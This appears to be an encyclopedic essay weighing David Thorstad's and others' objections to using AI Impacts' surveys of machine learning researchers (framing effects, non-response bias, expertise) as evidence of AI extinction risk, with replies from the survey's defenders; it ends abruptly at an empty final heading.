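# David Thorstad's critique of machine learning researcher surveys as evidence of AI extinction risk

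## The surveys and the two readings of them

Surveys of machine learning researchers are a common source of estimates of the dangers of advanced AI. The longest-running is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times since 2016. AI Impacts asks people who publish at leading AI venues when machines will match human abilities and how good or bad the consequences may be. The best-known result is that in every round, the median respondent has put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 5% or more.

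Writers on AI risk cite that figure as evidence of serious danger. In the critique associated with the philosopher David Thorstad, it is poor evidence of high risk for three reasons. The wording of a question can change the answers (a framing effect). People who take a survey may think differently from those who ignore it (non-response bias). Skill at building machine learning systems may not make someone good at judging whether such systems will end humanity.

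### Four rounds of one survey

The paper on the first round was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, which Grace wrote in October 2025. The respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two main machine learning conferences. AI Impacts surveyed researchers from the same two conferences in 2022 and expanded to six venues in 2023, which brought in about four times as many participants. Nearly all the questions in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also appeared in the two earlier rounds, so readers can compare the rounds.

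| Round | Where invitees had published | People contacted | Respondents | Response rate | Median answer on extinction or something as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 5% (outcome question) |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 5% (outcome question); 5% and 10% (explicit extinction questions) |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | about 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% of working addresses | 5% (outcome question); 5%, 5% and 10% (explicit extinction questions) |
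| 2024 | Leading AI venues | – | 1,580 | – | 10% or more (explicit extinction wording) |

AI Impacts collected the newest answers in 2024 and published them in September 2026. The announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, gives the number of respondents but not the number of people invited. The median in the last row is inferred from a figure that the blogger Scott Alexander drew from the full results. He reports that over half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, which would put the median at 10% or higher. It is hard to tell whether that is a rise since 2023, because one version of the extinction question already had a median of 10% that year.

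### What AI Impacts asked

Two kinds of question produce the extinction figures, and they differ in what they take for granted.

The outcome question has been in the survey since 2016. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity: "extremely good", "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The headline number is the share that goes to the last option. Someone who puts 45% on extremely good, 30% on good, 10% on neutral, 10% on bad and 5% on extremely bad would ordinarily be called an optimist, but their 5% still counts toward the headline number.

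AI Impacts added explicit extinction questions in 2022 and had three versions of them by 2023. These do not assume HLMI, and respondents type in a number of their own. All three concern the same event, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". What varies is the cause and the deadline:

- The broadest version names "future AI advances" as the cause and sets no time limit. The median in 2023 was 5%.
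- Another version keeps that cause and limits the period to the next 100 years. Its median was also 5%.
- The remaining version names "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. Its median was 10%.

Each respondent saw only one version, which AI Impacts picked at random. Random assignment makes the three groups alike on average, so a gap between their medians more likely comes from the wording than from the people. Oddly, the 2023 median was higher for extinction caused by losing control of AI than for extinction caused by AI advances in general, even though losing control is only one way those advances might cause extinction.

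Answers also varied widely around the medians. For the broadest version of the question, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers, more than three times the median. A mean that far above the median suggests that a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 put the chance at 10% or more.

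None of these figures is a probability of extinction alone. The surveys use extinction as the example of an "extremely bad" outcome, and the explicit questions also include permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer have any say over what happens to them. A respondent could honestly answer 5% while thinking extinction very unlikely.

### How the figures become evidence of risk

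Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, recently used the surveys in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) to argue against the idea that AI companies talk about extinction to raise their share prices or win favourable regulation. One of his arguments is that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, and his first evidence for this is the 2024 round of ESPAI. He describes the 1,580 respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation, and reports that over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment and that 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. He adds that the numbers would probably be higher today.

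Alexander needs only a fact about opinion for that argument. If many researchers with no shares to sell are worried, the worry is not a sales pitch. (The figures he quotes do not compare academics with company staff, so they cannot show by themselves that the two groups are equally concerned.) But a reader who learns that most of a large group of "AI experts" see a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe will probably draw conclusions about the risk itself as well as about expert opinion. The essay does little to separate the two, and it goes straight on to the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI.

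Other uses of the surveys have been less precise. After the 2022 round, a claim circulated that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. This claim left out disempowerment and referred to AI researchers in general, although the respondents were 17% of the people AI Impacts had contacted.

Treating the median as an estimate of the actual risk requires three assumptions. The first is that respondents would give similar answers if the question were worded differently. The second is that the researchers who answered hold much the same views as those who didn't. The third is that the collective judgement of machine learning researchers bears some relation to how likely the catastrophe is. Each of the three objections challenges one of these assumptions, and the inference to a high risk fails if any of the assumptions is wrong by enough.

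### Thorstad and the case against exaggerated risk

Thorstad is an assistant professor of philosophy at Vanderbilt University. *#18 David Thorstad*, an interview on the podcast Bio(un)ethical, also introduces him as a senior research affiliate of the Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford centre that did much to develop longtermism. Longtermism is the view that the best thing to do is often whatever is best for the far future. His blog, Reflective Altruism, addresses effective altruism, the movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and that has come to treat AI as a leading threat to humanity. He criticizes the movement but shares many of its starting points. He says he likes science, mathematics and decision theory, and wants to show how someone with those tastes might still reject longtermism.

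Thorstad's series "Exaggerating the risks" argues that many claims overstate existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The first 17 parts cover climate change, a report on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and engineered pandemics (Thorstad 2024, *Blog update*). By the start of 2026 the series had reached Part 20, on the timeline forecasts behind the AI 2027 scenario. Two of the early lessons Thorstad draws are that risk estimates can be too high by orders of magnitude and that the evidence behind them is sometimes very slim. No post by Thorstad on the researcher surveys has been found. The 2024 list contains none, and the objections credited to him appear mainly in the words of other critics.

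Thorstad argues only that the answers do not support a high estimate of the risk. He can accept that respondents gave those answers and meant them, and he does not have to claim that the risk is low. If all three objections succeed, the surveys drop out of the evidence and the probability of extinction depends on the remaining arguments. Concluding that the risk is small requires separate reasons. Thorstad has offered some in his academic work, where he argues against the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly far surpass human intelligence, and against theorems that are supposed to show that AI systems will tend to seek power.

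Thorstad's remarks about his own papers suggest why a bare percentage would not persuade him. Effective altruists often state a personal probability for whatever they are discussing. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad explains that he leaves such numbers out of his papers because his arguments do not adequately support any particular figure, and referees would rightly object. Most survey answers would do poorly by that standard, since respondents give a number without the reasoning that might justify it. His remarks concern academic papers, however, and applying them to surveys is an extension. A defender could reply that surveys are only meant to collect opinions.

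Another exchange on the same forum bears more directly on the 5% figure. A reader of the series suggested that people who know very little about an existential risk tend to give it a probability between 1% and 90%, although such thin evidence is equally consistent with values many orders of magnitude below 1%. Thorstad replied that the reader had his view "exactly right". He added that even a 1% chance of literal extinction this century should be "life-alteringly frightening" on many moral views, including his own, and that most plausible ways of resisting the focus on existential risk would have to put the probability a fair bit lower.

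The probability of extinction therefore matters a great deal to Thorstad's argument. A 1% chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which would justify a very large effort to protect them without any appeal to the far future. A median of 5% is five times that threshold. If the surveys were good evidence, they would do much to settle the practical question against him, whatever he might show about longtermism.

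In a paper on the value of preventing existential catastrophe, Thorstad argues that high levels of risk make prevention less valuable than longtermists suppose, because if humanity escapes one disaster, it is likely to meet another before it can enjoy the long future that was supposed to make prevention so valuable. That argument weakens the claim that prevention has astronomical value, but it doesn't change the 80 million figure.

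The 1% in his remark and the 5% in the surveys also measure different things. Thorstad was writing about extinction within this century. Only one of the survey's questions has a time limit, of 100years, and it counts permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. A respondent who answered 5% might therefore assign a probability below 1% to the outcome Thorstad calls frightening. The published medians do not separate extinction from disempowerment.

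### The defenders' reading

The people who run and defend the surveys mostly make weaker claims than the ones their critics attack. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised several objections to the 2023 round, and Grace replied there that it matters whether most researchers are concerned. She also called the "general belief in a non-minuscule risk" much more telling than the exact percentage, in a remark the news site BreezyScroll carried around that time. On this view, the surveys record opinion in a profession, and the interesting finding is how few of its members rule out catastrophe.

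The detailed answers from 2023 support her. AI Impacts reported that 68% of participants thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, and that nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The median answer was 5% or more on all four questions. These results count against the view that only a fringe of philosophers and science fiction readers worries about extinction, because many working researchers, most of them hopeful about the technology, do not put the chance near zero.

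Another strength of ESPAI is that AI Impacts chose its invitees by where they had published, not by what they thought about AI risk. The Harvard study shows how much this can matter. Its organisers asked the audience of a public event on AI existential risk a version of the broadest extinction question, and the median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% in ESPAI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* attributes the gap partly to self-selection, along with changes to the question and two years of AI progress between the surveys.

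Defenders are also willing to drop the claim that the respondents have special authority. In a forum discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a commenter doubted that so broad a group could all be experts. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI systems on human feedback, replied that the aim was to survey machine learning researchers, and that he did not think "expert" was meant to imply particular expertise about risk. He pointed out that the paper itself stresses how few respondents have thought at length about the long-term effects of AI.

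That concession greatly weakens the objection from expertise, at least against this reading. A poll can show that doctors are worried about a new drug even if none of them has studied it. But the concession also limits the surveys' use, because a record of opinion does not supply a probability of extinction to multiply by eight billion lives. Grace's reading can justify taking the arguments for AI risk seriously and examining them more closely, but it cannot replace them.

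The other two objections apply to both readings. If a small change in wording can move the median a lot, it is unclear what researchers believe. The survey also overstates how common the worry is if worried researchers were much more likely to reply.

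## Whether the wording of the questions shapes the answers

How much a framing effect matters depends on its size. If different wording cut the median from 5% to 3%, the median would still be well above the 1% risk that Thorstad calls frightening. If it cut the median to one in a million, the surveys would give almost no support to a high estimate.

Thorstad has written about where such percentages come from, though not about survey wording. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on Reflective Altruism, he criticizes longtermists who give a striking claim about the future a "nontrivial" probability, such as 1%, without offering new evidence for it. He argues that most such claims deserve far lower probabilities. For example, he would put the probability that everyone will one day be tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols below 10^-100. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell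 replied that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad can't assume his own starting point is right.

A survey replaces one writer's hunch with the answers of thousands of researchers, but it can settle that disagreement only if their percentages reflect what they believe and depend little on how the question is asked.

### Tasks and occupations

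The largest framing effect in ESPAI concerns dates. AI Impacts asks some respondents when HLMI will be feasible and others when "full automation of labor" will be. Full automation of labor means that unaided machines can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. AI Impacts tells both groups to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

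An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or perhaps one large task, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Full automation should then arrive no later than HLMI, but respondents put it much later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2023 forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, a gap of 69 years. The gap was 104 years in 2022 and more than 60 in 2016. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on the results, asked whether respondents expected people to build machines that were better at everything and then "sit on that for several generations".

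Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they list several differences between the two sets of questions. They told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They first asked the other group about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked them to name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite being instructed not to.

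Forecasts also depend on whether the question supplies the probabilities or the dates. In the "fixed-probabilities" version, respondents see the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and say how many years it will take to reach each one. In the "fixed-years" version, they see dates, such as 10 and 20 years from now, and give the probability that HLMI will be feasible by then. Both versions collect the same information, but in 2023 the forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed years. The fixed-years version produced later forecasts in the earlier rounds too. AI Impacts doesn't know which version is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight.

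The way analysts combine the answers also affects the dates. Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), describes two steps that require judgement: fitting a continuous curve to each person's three answers, and merging the curves into one. Grace and colleagues averaged the curves, but when people disagree, the result can depend heavily on a single respondent. Suppose that half of the respondents are sure HLMI will arrive in 10 years and the other half are sure it will take 90. The average curve reaches 50% in year 10. If one person moves from the first group to the second, the curve does not reach 50% until year 90.

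Real answers are much more spread out than those in the example, but the example suggests why a modest change in opinion could move the 50% date by decades. The 10% dates for HLMI and full automation, 2027 and 2037, were only ten years apart.

### From dates to extinction

One might expect the extinction answers to be even less stable, since machine learning researchers work on AI progress every day but have no experience of human extinction. Grace and colleagues accept that if seemingly unimportant changes to a question produce large changes in the answers, then even the combined answer to any one version is not an accurate guide to the truth.

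Wording would have to affect probabilities much more than it affected dates to justify a very low estimate of extinction risk. Measured from 2023, respondents expected full automation in 93 years and HLMI in 24, a ratio of nearly four. Dividing the 5% median estimate of extinction risk by four gives 1.25%, which is still above Thorstad's threshold. This is only a rough guide to scale, because a framing effect may differ in size between dates and probabilities. Wording also does not always change the answers. When AI Impacts added an example about bias and fairness to its definition of AI safety research, respondents were no more or less likely to want the field to have higher priority.

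Grace's main reply is that AI Impacts has already asked about extinction in different ways. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she points out that everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about such outcomes, and that the median answer to every version was at least 5%. She also argues that the answers to the different versions support one another, because a 5% chance of catastrophe within 100 years implies at least a 5% chance with no time limit, and a 5% chance of catastrophe through loss of control implies at least a 5% chance from AI in general. She concludes that the group as a whole puts the risk at 5% or more.

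Even the one median of 10% is less of an outlier than it looks, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a median can jump from 5% to 10% if a few respondents answer differently. Between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance on the three explicit extinction questions, and the median reaches 10% once that share passes half. The averages were closer together, at 16.2% for the broadest version and 19.4% for the version about losing control.

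The similarity of the medians is good evidence that the answers do not depend on the particular differences AI Impacts tested. But comparing the four versions can't show the effect of features they share, such as mentioning human extinction and asking for a percentage. If either feature raises the numbers, it raises them in every version, so the medians will be similar but too high.

The order of the questions may also make the answers agree. Respondents answer the outcome question first and an explicit extinction question near the end of the survey. Someone who gave 5% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" may repeat the figure just to be consistent.

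### Percentages and odds

An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that asking for a percentage could greatly affect the answers people give. The institute asked college graduates about existential risk in two ways. In one, it asked for a percentage. In the other, it first showed people the odds of a few rare events (death by lightning, for instance, at 1 in 300,000) and had them answer in the form "1 in X".

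The median was 5% in the first format and 1 in 15 million in the second, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post that criticizes a later survey by the institute. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. Grace and colleagues also report a difference of nearly six orders of magnitude, but they describe the question as about existential risk from AI, while the post describes it as about human extinction by 2100.

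An effect of that size would greatly change how much the risk matters in practice. A 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance amounts to about 530.

The experiment does not show which answer is better, though one implies a major threat and the other a negligible one. Asking for a percentage may push estimates up, because 5% looks small on a scale from 0 to 100 and there is little room below it. The lightning example may push them down, because it suggests that the right answer is tiny. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Replying to the forum post, a researcher at the institute called the result a problem of measuring very low probabilities and preferred to keep the word "framing" mainly for how a question is phrased.

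Grace answers the worry in the FAQ under the heading "When people say '5%' do they mean a much smaller chance?" She gives four reasons to doubt it:

- A respondent who really believed in a 0.0001% chance and felt obliged to type a whole number would type 0% or 1%. It is hard to see how they would get to 5%.
- Many respondents gave much higher answers. If 5% means less than 1%, it is unclear what 10% or 50% means, and it would be strange for the true opinions to include many above 10% and hardly any around 5%.
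- As far as Grace knows, researchers have seen the effect only once, and nobody has shown that the lower answers are more reliable.
- People who think more about AI risk should come across other examples of unlikely events and lower their estimates. In fact, respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

The first reason is evidence against the idea that respondents had a tiny number in mind and rounded it up. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that they had no number in mind until AI Impacts asked for one. When the institute asked the college graduates for a percentage, they answered 5%, which is also the usual ESPAI median. So people can answer 5% in one format even though similar people give a minute probability in another.

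Grace's point about the higher answers is stronger, but it supports the average better than the median. At least half of the people who answered the broadest extinction question gave 5% or less, so if all of them meant something tiny, the median would be tiny too. But at most 59% of respondents answered below 10%, so even if all of them meant zero, the average would fall by less than six points and stay above 10%. To dismiss the risk altogether, a critic would need to show that the format inflated the high answers too.

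The evidence from people who have thought more about the subject is hard to interpret, because they may have started thinking about it when they were already worried and had higher estimates. Grace and colleagues also suggest that their respondents' expertise and quantitative training might protect them from an effect seen in college graduates. That is plausible, and AI Impacts could test it. It already assigns versions of its questions at random, so it could ask one group of researchers for a percentage and another for odds, with and without examples.

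### What the questions assume and leave out

Two machine learning researchers raised different objections to the wording in the article by Scientific American. Thomas Dietterich objected that some of the questions assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. This is true of the outcome question. A respondent who answers 5% there is giving a conditional probability, meaning the chance of an extremely bad result if HLMI exists. To get the overall chance of such a result from HLMI, the respondent has to multiply by the chance that HLMI is ever built:

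- If HLMI is 90% likely, the overall chance is 0.9 × 5% = 4.5%.
- If it is 50% likely, the overall chance is 2.5%.
- If it is 20% likely, the overall chance is 1%.

The correction is therefore small unless HLMI is improbable. The 2023 forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, and the chance that it will ever be built is at least that high. This suggests an overall figure between 2.5% and 5%, though combining a median from one question with a forecast from another is crude. Dietterich's objection also largely doesn't affect the explicit extinction questions, since they do not assume HLMI and their medians are no lower. The version about losing control is a partial exception because it refers to "future advanced AI systems". Some respondents may have assumed that such systems would exist, which could help explain its higher median.

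Tim van Erven complained that the survey invites speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. He called such notions vague and hyped-up, and said people use them to draw attention away from more urgent problems. A respondent who gives a percentage for an unspecified catastrophe may be reporting little more than unease, and two people who both answer 5% may be imagining quite different events.

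A more specific question would not necessarily produce lower answers. The version of the question about losing control comes closest to naming a mechanism, and it had the highest median. Describing a particular route to disaster may make the disaster easier to imagine. Van Erven's objection is better understood as a doubt about what the answers mean than as a reason to think they are too high.

Some researchers also suspected that AI Impacts' funding, which has included money from Effective Altruism Funds, had influenced how it framed the extinction questions. Grace replies in the FAQ that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has little incentive to please any particular funder.

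### Greatest worries and probabilities

Another way to test the effect of mentioning extinction is to leave it out and see how many people bring it up themselves. A team led by Cian O'Donovan surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and included an open question about what worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's article on the results. Malicious use came up in 11% of answers, misuse in 10%, misinformation in 9% and jobs in 7%.

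The 3% and the 5% measure different things. O'Donovan's 3% is the share of researchers who gave existential risk as their greatest worry, while ESPAI's 5% is the median probability that respondents assigned to a catastrophe. If every researcher put the chance of extinction at 5% but worried more about misinformation, which is already happening, nobody would name extinction in answer to an open question about their greatest worry, and ESPAI would still report a median of 5%.

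The two attitudes go together among ESPAI's respondents. In the same survey that produced the 5% medians, AI Impacts asked 1,345 of them about eleven possible harms over the next 30 years. 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a larger share than for any other harm.

The subtitle of the team's article, "Our survey suggests not", is therefore too strong. People can be concerned about something that isn't their greatest concern, and Responsible AI UK adds that a larger group of respondents worried about the control or alignment of future advanced AI. Some of those worries might fall under ESPAI's phrase "permanent and severe disempowerment". The open question does show that extinction is seldom the first danger researchers think of. Most of those who give it a 5% chance in ESPAI do so because they were asked about it.

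## Whether those who answered resemble those who did not

According to figures published by AI Impacts, 15,681 researchers with working email addresses did not reply to its 2023 survey. If they worry less about extinction than those who replied, the survey's median is too high, however well AI Impacts worded the questions.

Alexander raised this problem in 2021, five years before he cited the surveys as proof that experts are worried. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that the least speculative researchers might find the whole issue stupid and never return the survey. A commenter, "lilly", made the argument at greater length in January 2024, in the forum discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. Lilly wrote that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about AI risk, so they may not have opened the survey, and would probably have answered it differently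 from those who did.

Both parts of that argument have to be true. The error in any percentage the survey reports is

error = (share of people who did not respond) × (respondents' percentage − non-respondents' percentage).

At a response rate of 15%, a gap of 10 points between those who answered and those who did not produces an error of 8.5 points. If the two groups do not differ, the low response rate causes no error.

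### Skipped questions and the 3% figure

Critics of ESPAI have sometimes confused two kinds of non-response. Unit non-response occurs when a person does not take the survey at all, and item non-response occurs when someone takes it but skips a question or drops out partway.

One criticism of the 2022 round is that only 3% of the people AI Impacts contacted answered the question about extinction. That figure is roughly right, since AI Impacts contacted 4,271 people and 149 answered the broadest version of the question. But AI Impacts assigns the versions at random, and most of the 738 respondents never saw that one, so the low count doesn't mean that four out of five refused to answer. Another 162 people answered the version about losing control. *2022 ai expert survey results*, AI Impacts' summary, mentions that different people got the two versions.

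A small random subset makes a result less precise but does not bias it. With 149 answers, the margin of error on a share near one half is about 8 percentage points.

Respondents skipped very few questions in the 2023 survey. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace reports that 97% of respondents answered the outcome question and 95% answered one of the explicit extinction questions. People most often skipped the question about when machines will be able to do the job of an AI researcher, but 90% of those who saw it still answered. About 95% of those who started the survey reached the end.

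Grace also works out a worst case, in which the 5% of respondents who dropped out were the least worried of all, and the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped the extinction question. The true medians would then lie at about the 45th and 47.5th percentiles of the recorded answers, both of which are still 5%. So skipped questions cannot explain the result, and the remaining doubt is about the people who never started the survey.

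### What people knew when they decided

People can avoid a survey because it asks about extinction only if they know that it does. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts wrote to each researcher individually, sent reminders and usually offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work, partly to give people without strong opinions a reason to take part.

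According to Grace, about 15% of those who saw any questions left without answering one. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction, so she thinks many left before reaching it. But at least one researcher, Dietterich, refused because of what he read. He objected to the assumption that HLMI will be built, and told Scientific American that he had declined to take part after seeing the questions.

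Grace also argues that if the subject put many people off, more of them would have quit when they reached the extinction questions. That is reasonable evidence, but it is much easier to delete an email invitation than to quit a survey partway through. A person who has already spent ten minutes on it and expects to be paid may finish despite disliking the questions.

Other invitees may have recognised the organisers. AI Impacts has links to the AI safety community, and the invitation linked to earlier rounds of the survey. In 2022 Grace tried different combinations of names and logos, including Oxford University, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a group long associated with warnings about AI extinction) and no affiliation. Before reminders, the response rate was 8% to 9% for every logo. Response rates varied more by affiliation, but Grace could not distinguish any pattern from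 chance.

She says this was not a careful experiment. It also has another weakness, because a logo could attract worried researchers and put off an equal number of sceptics without changing the response rate. A better test would compare the answers from researchers who received each version of the invitation.

The results over time are more reassuring. The median answer to the outcome question was the same in 2016, when few people had heard of AI Impacts, and in 2023, when the survey added four venues whose authors were less likely to have seen an earlier round.

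Suspicion of the organisers' funding can also affect who takes part. A critic quoted by Scientific American said that people were increasingly unhappy about effective altruism setting the agenda for AI, and researchers who feel that way may ignore a survey they associate with the movement. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct. In the FAQ, she adds that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then feel obliged to create some.

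### Comparing the two groups

In 2023, AI Impacts looked up public information about many non-respondents and compared them with respondents. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But they made up only about a tenth of the researchers contacted, so correcting for their lower response rate would change the results little. If the share of women giving a high estimate were 20 percentage points below the share of men, the correction would be less than one point.

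People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate. As a group they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation makes the survey slightly understate concern.

These comparisons are useful, but they only detect differences of opinion that correlate with gender, region or another trait that AI Impacts could look up. Two men of the same age at the same university may have opposite views of AI risk, and their web pages would not show which of them is more likely to answer.

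Grace's strongest argument avoids this problem by using what respondents said about themselves. The survey asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, "a great deal", which Grace treats as a rough upper limit on the share in the AI safety community. She then looked only at those who answered "a little" or "very little", meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median estimate was 5%, the same as for the whole group.

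This rules out the simplest version of the objection, in which committed worriers answer in large numbers and raise the median, because removing all of them makes no difference. But Alexander worried in 2021 about missing sceptics, and removing the worriers does not correct for the sceptics' absence. Among researchers who have hardly thought about AI risk, some will have a vague feeling that AI could go badly and others a vague feeling that the subject is silly. If the first group is somewhat more willing to spend 15 minutes on a survey about the future of AI, the median among respondents who have thought little about the risk will also be too high.

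### How large the bias would have to be

In the forum discussion, Christiano asked lilly to estimate the size of the bias. Roughly 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. He said that if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as unworried ones, the true share would be about 20%. He found a threefold effect implausible for a survey presented as about AI progress, and would have been surprised even by a twofold one. The largest differences between demographic groups, such as academics and industry researchers, were about 1.5 to one. An effect of that size would put the true share between 30% and 50%, depending on its direction.

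The same method can test the 5% median. Suppose 58% of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more and 15% of invitees responded. Out of every 100 people invited, 8.7 then answered 5% or more and 6.3 gave a lower answer. The table gives the response rates that would produce those numbers, depending on the true share of researchers who would answer 5% or more.

| True share who would answer 5% or more | Their response rate | Everyone else's response rate | Ratio |
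|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 15% | 15% | 1 |
| 50% | 17.4% | 12.6% | 1.4 |
| 40% | 21.8% | 10.5% | 2.1 |
| 25% | 34.8% | 8.4% | 4.1 |

The population median falls below 5% if fewer than about 48.6% of non-respondents would answer 5% or more, which is less than ten points below the share among respondents. For this to happen, people with higher estimates would only need to have been about 1.4 times as likely to respond as those with lower estimates, which is within the range that Christiano considers normal.

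The researchers who looked at the questions and left could alone account for a gap of that size. If all of them would have answered below 5%, the share answering 5% or more among everyone who saw the questions would be 0.85 × 58%, or 49.3%. This is an extreme assumption, since many left before extinction came up, but it shows that the room for bias Grace calls "small" is large enough to bring the median below 5%.

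So the surveys do not establish that most machine learning researchers put the chance at 5% or more. Most may well do so, but a modest, undetectable bias in who answered could have made a minority look like a majority.

The worry would be rare only if the bias were much larger. If only a quarter of researchers held the higher estimates, they must have been about four times as likely as the others to respond, and more than a third of them must have answered an unsolicited email. Christiano doubts that views on risk could have even a twofold effect on response, because many other traits would then presumably have effects just as large, and they could not all have such large effects at once.

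A median just below 5% would also do little to support Thorstad's argument, since his threshold is 1%. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%, and the rest gave a higher number. If nearly all of the rest answered 1% or more, the true median would be below 1% only if people with such answers were about three times as likely to respond as people with lower ones.

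The average is even harder to attribute to non-response, which alone could not reduce it to a negligible level. *ai impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in ai* reports a mean probability of 9% for an extremely bad outcome, across 2,704 answers. With a response rate of about 15%, the average over all invitees would be about 0.15 × 9%, or 1.35%, even if every non-respondent had answered exactly 0%. For the broadest extinction question, whose mean was 16.2%, it would be 2.4%. Some people will think the average is a poor summary of a group's opinion, because a minority of very high answers produces much of it.

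### Response rates and money

lilly did not offer a number in reply to Christiano, but argued that a response rate of 15% is too low to rule out bias whatever its likely size. Leading medical journals apply a similar standard: by lilly's account, JAMA asks for response rates above 60% and the BMJ for more than 65%. lilly also reported that a computer science professor, who was sympathetic to worries about AI, had said that the survey results did not match the level of concern among colleagues. Christiano's own impression of academic opinion was broadly consistent with the results. Neither impression is worth much as evidence, because people's friends and colleagues are not a random sample either.

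Surveys of AI researchers would hardly ever meet the medical journals' standard. O'Donovan's survey had a response rate of 4%, and Grace notes that it apparently excluded a fifth of its completed forms. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey sent to 1,090 people, about 10% of whom answered. Grace also cites an analysis of 199 surveys on many subjects, in which the median response rate was 26% but the expected rate for mailing lists of more than 20,000 was around 10%. The AI Impacts survey therefore did fairly well for its kind. This is a reasonable defence of its methods, but the lack of answers from the other 85% is still just as much of a problem.

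lilly proposed a different design, in which AI Impacts would invite a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and pay them $100 each. If 30% responded, the payments would come to $120,000, less than the roughly $138,000 that lilly estimated for the 2023 survey. Grace answered that AI Impacts had tried $100 the year before and "if anything it lowered the response rate". lilly found a decrease hard to believe and asked whether it was statistically significant. Grace did not give the figures in that exchange.

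Christiano suggested that if people take the survey for the money, their opinions have less influence on who responds. But if doubling the payment brings in nobody new, money may not be what decides whether most people respond, and interest in the subject could have more influence.

A higher response rate would be useful mainly for testing whether people who don't respond would answer differently. AI Impacts could recruit some of the people who normally ignore the survey, with larger payments or more persistent reminders, and compare their answers with everyone else's. If these reluctant respondents gave much lower probabilities, that would be good evidence that people who never respond would too. Christiano liked the idea of a smaller, better-paid sample for this purpose, and Grace's FAQ lists paying some respondents much more than $50 as something AI Impacts could still do.

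In 2024 AI Impacts also gave non-respondents a link to explain why they did not want to take part, and twelve people used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down or attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. Twelve answers are far too few to estimate how common this motive is, and people who explain why they ignore surveys are unusual among non-respondents.

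### The newest results

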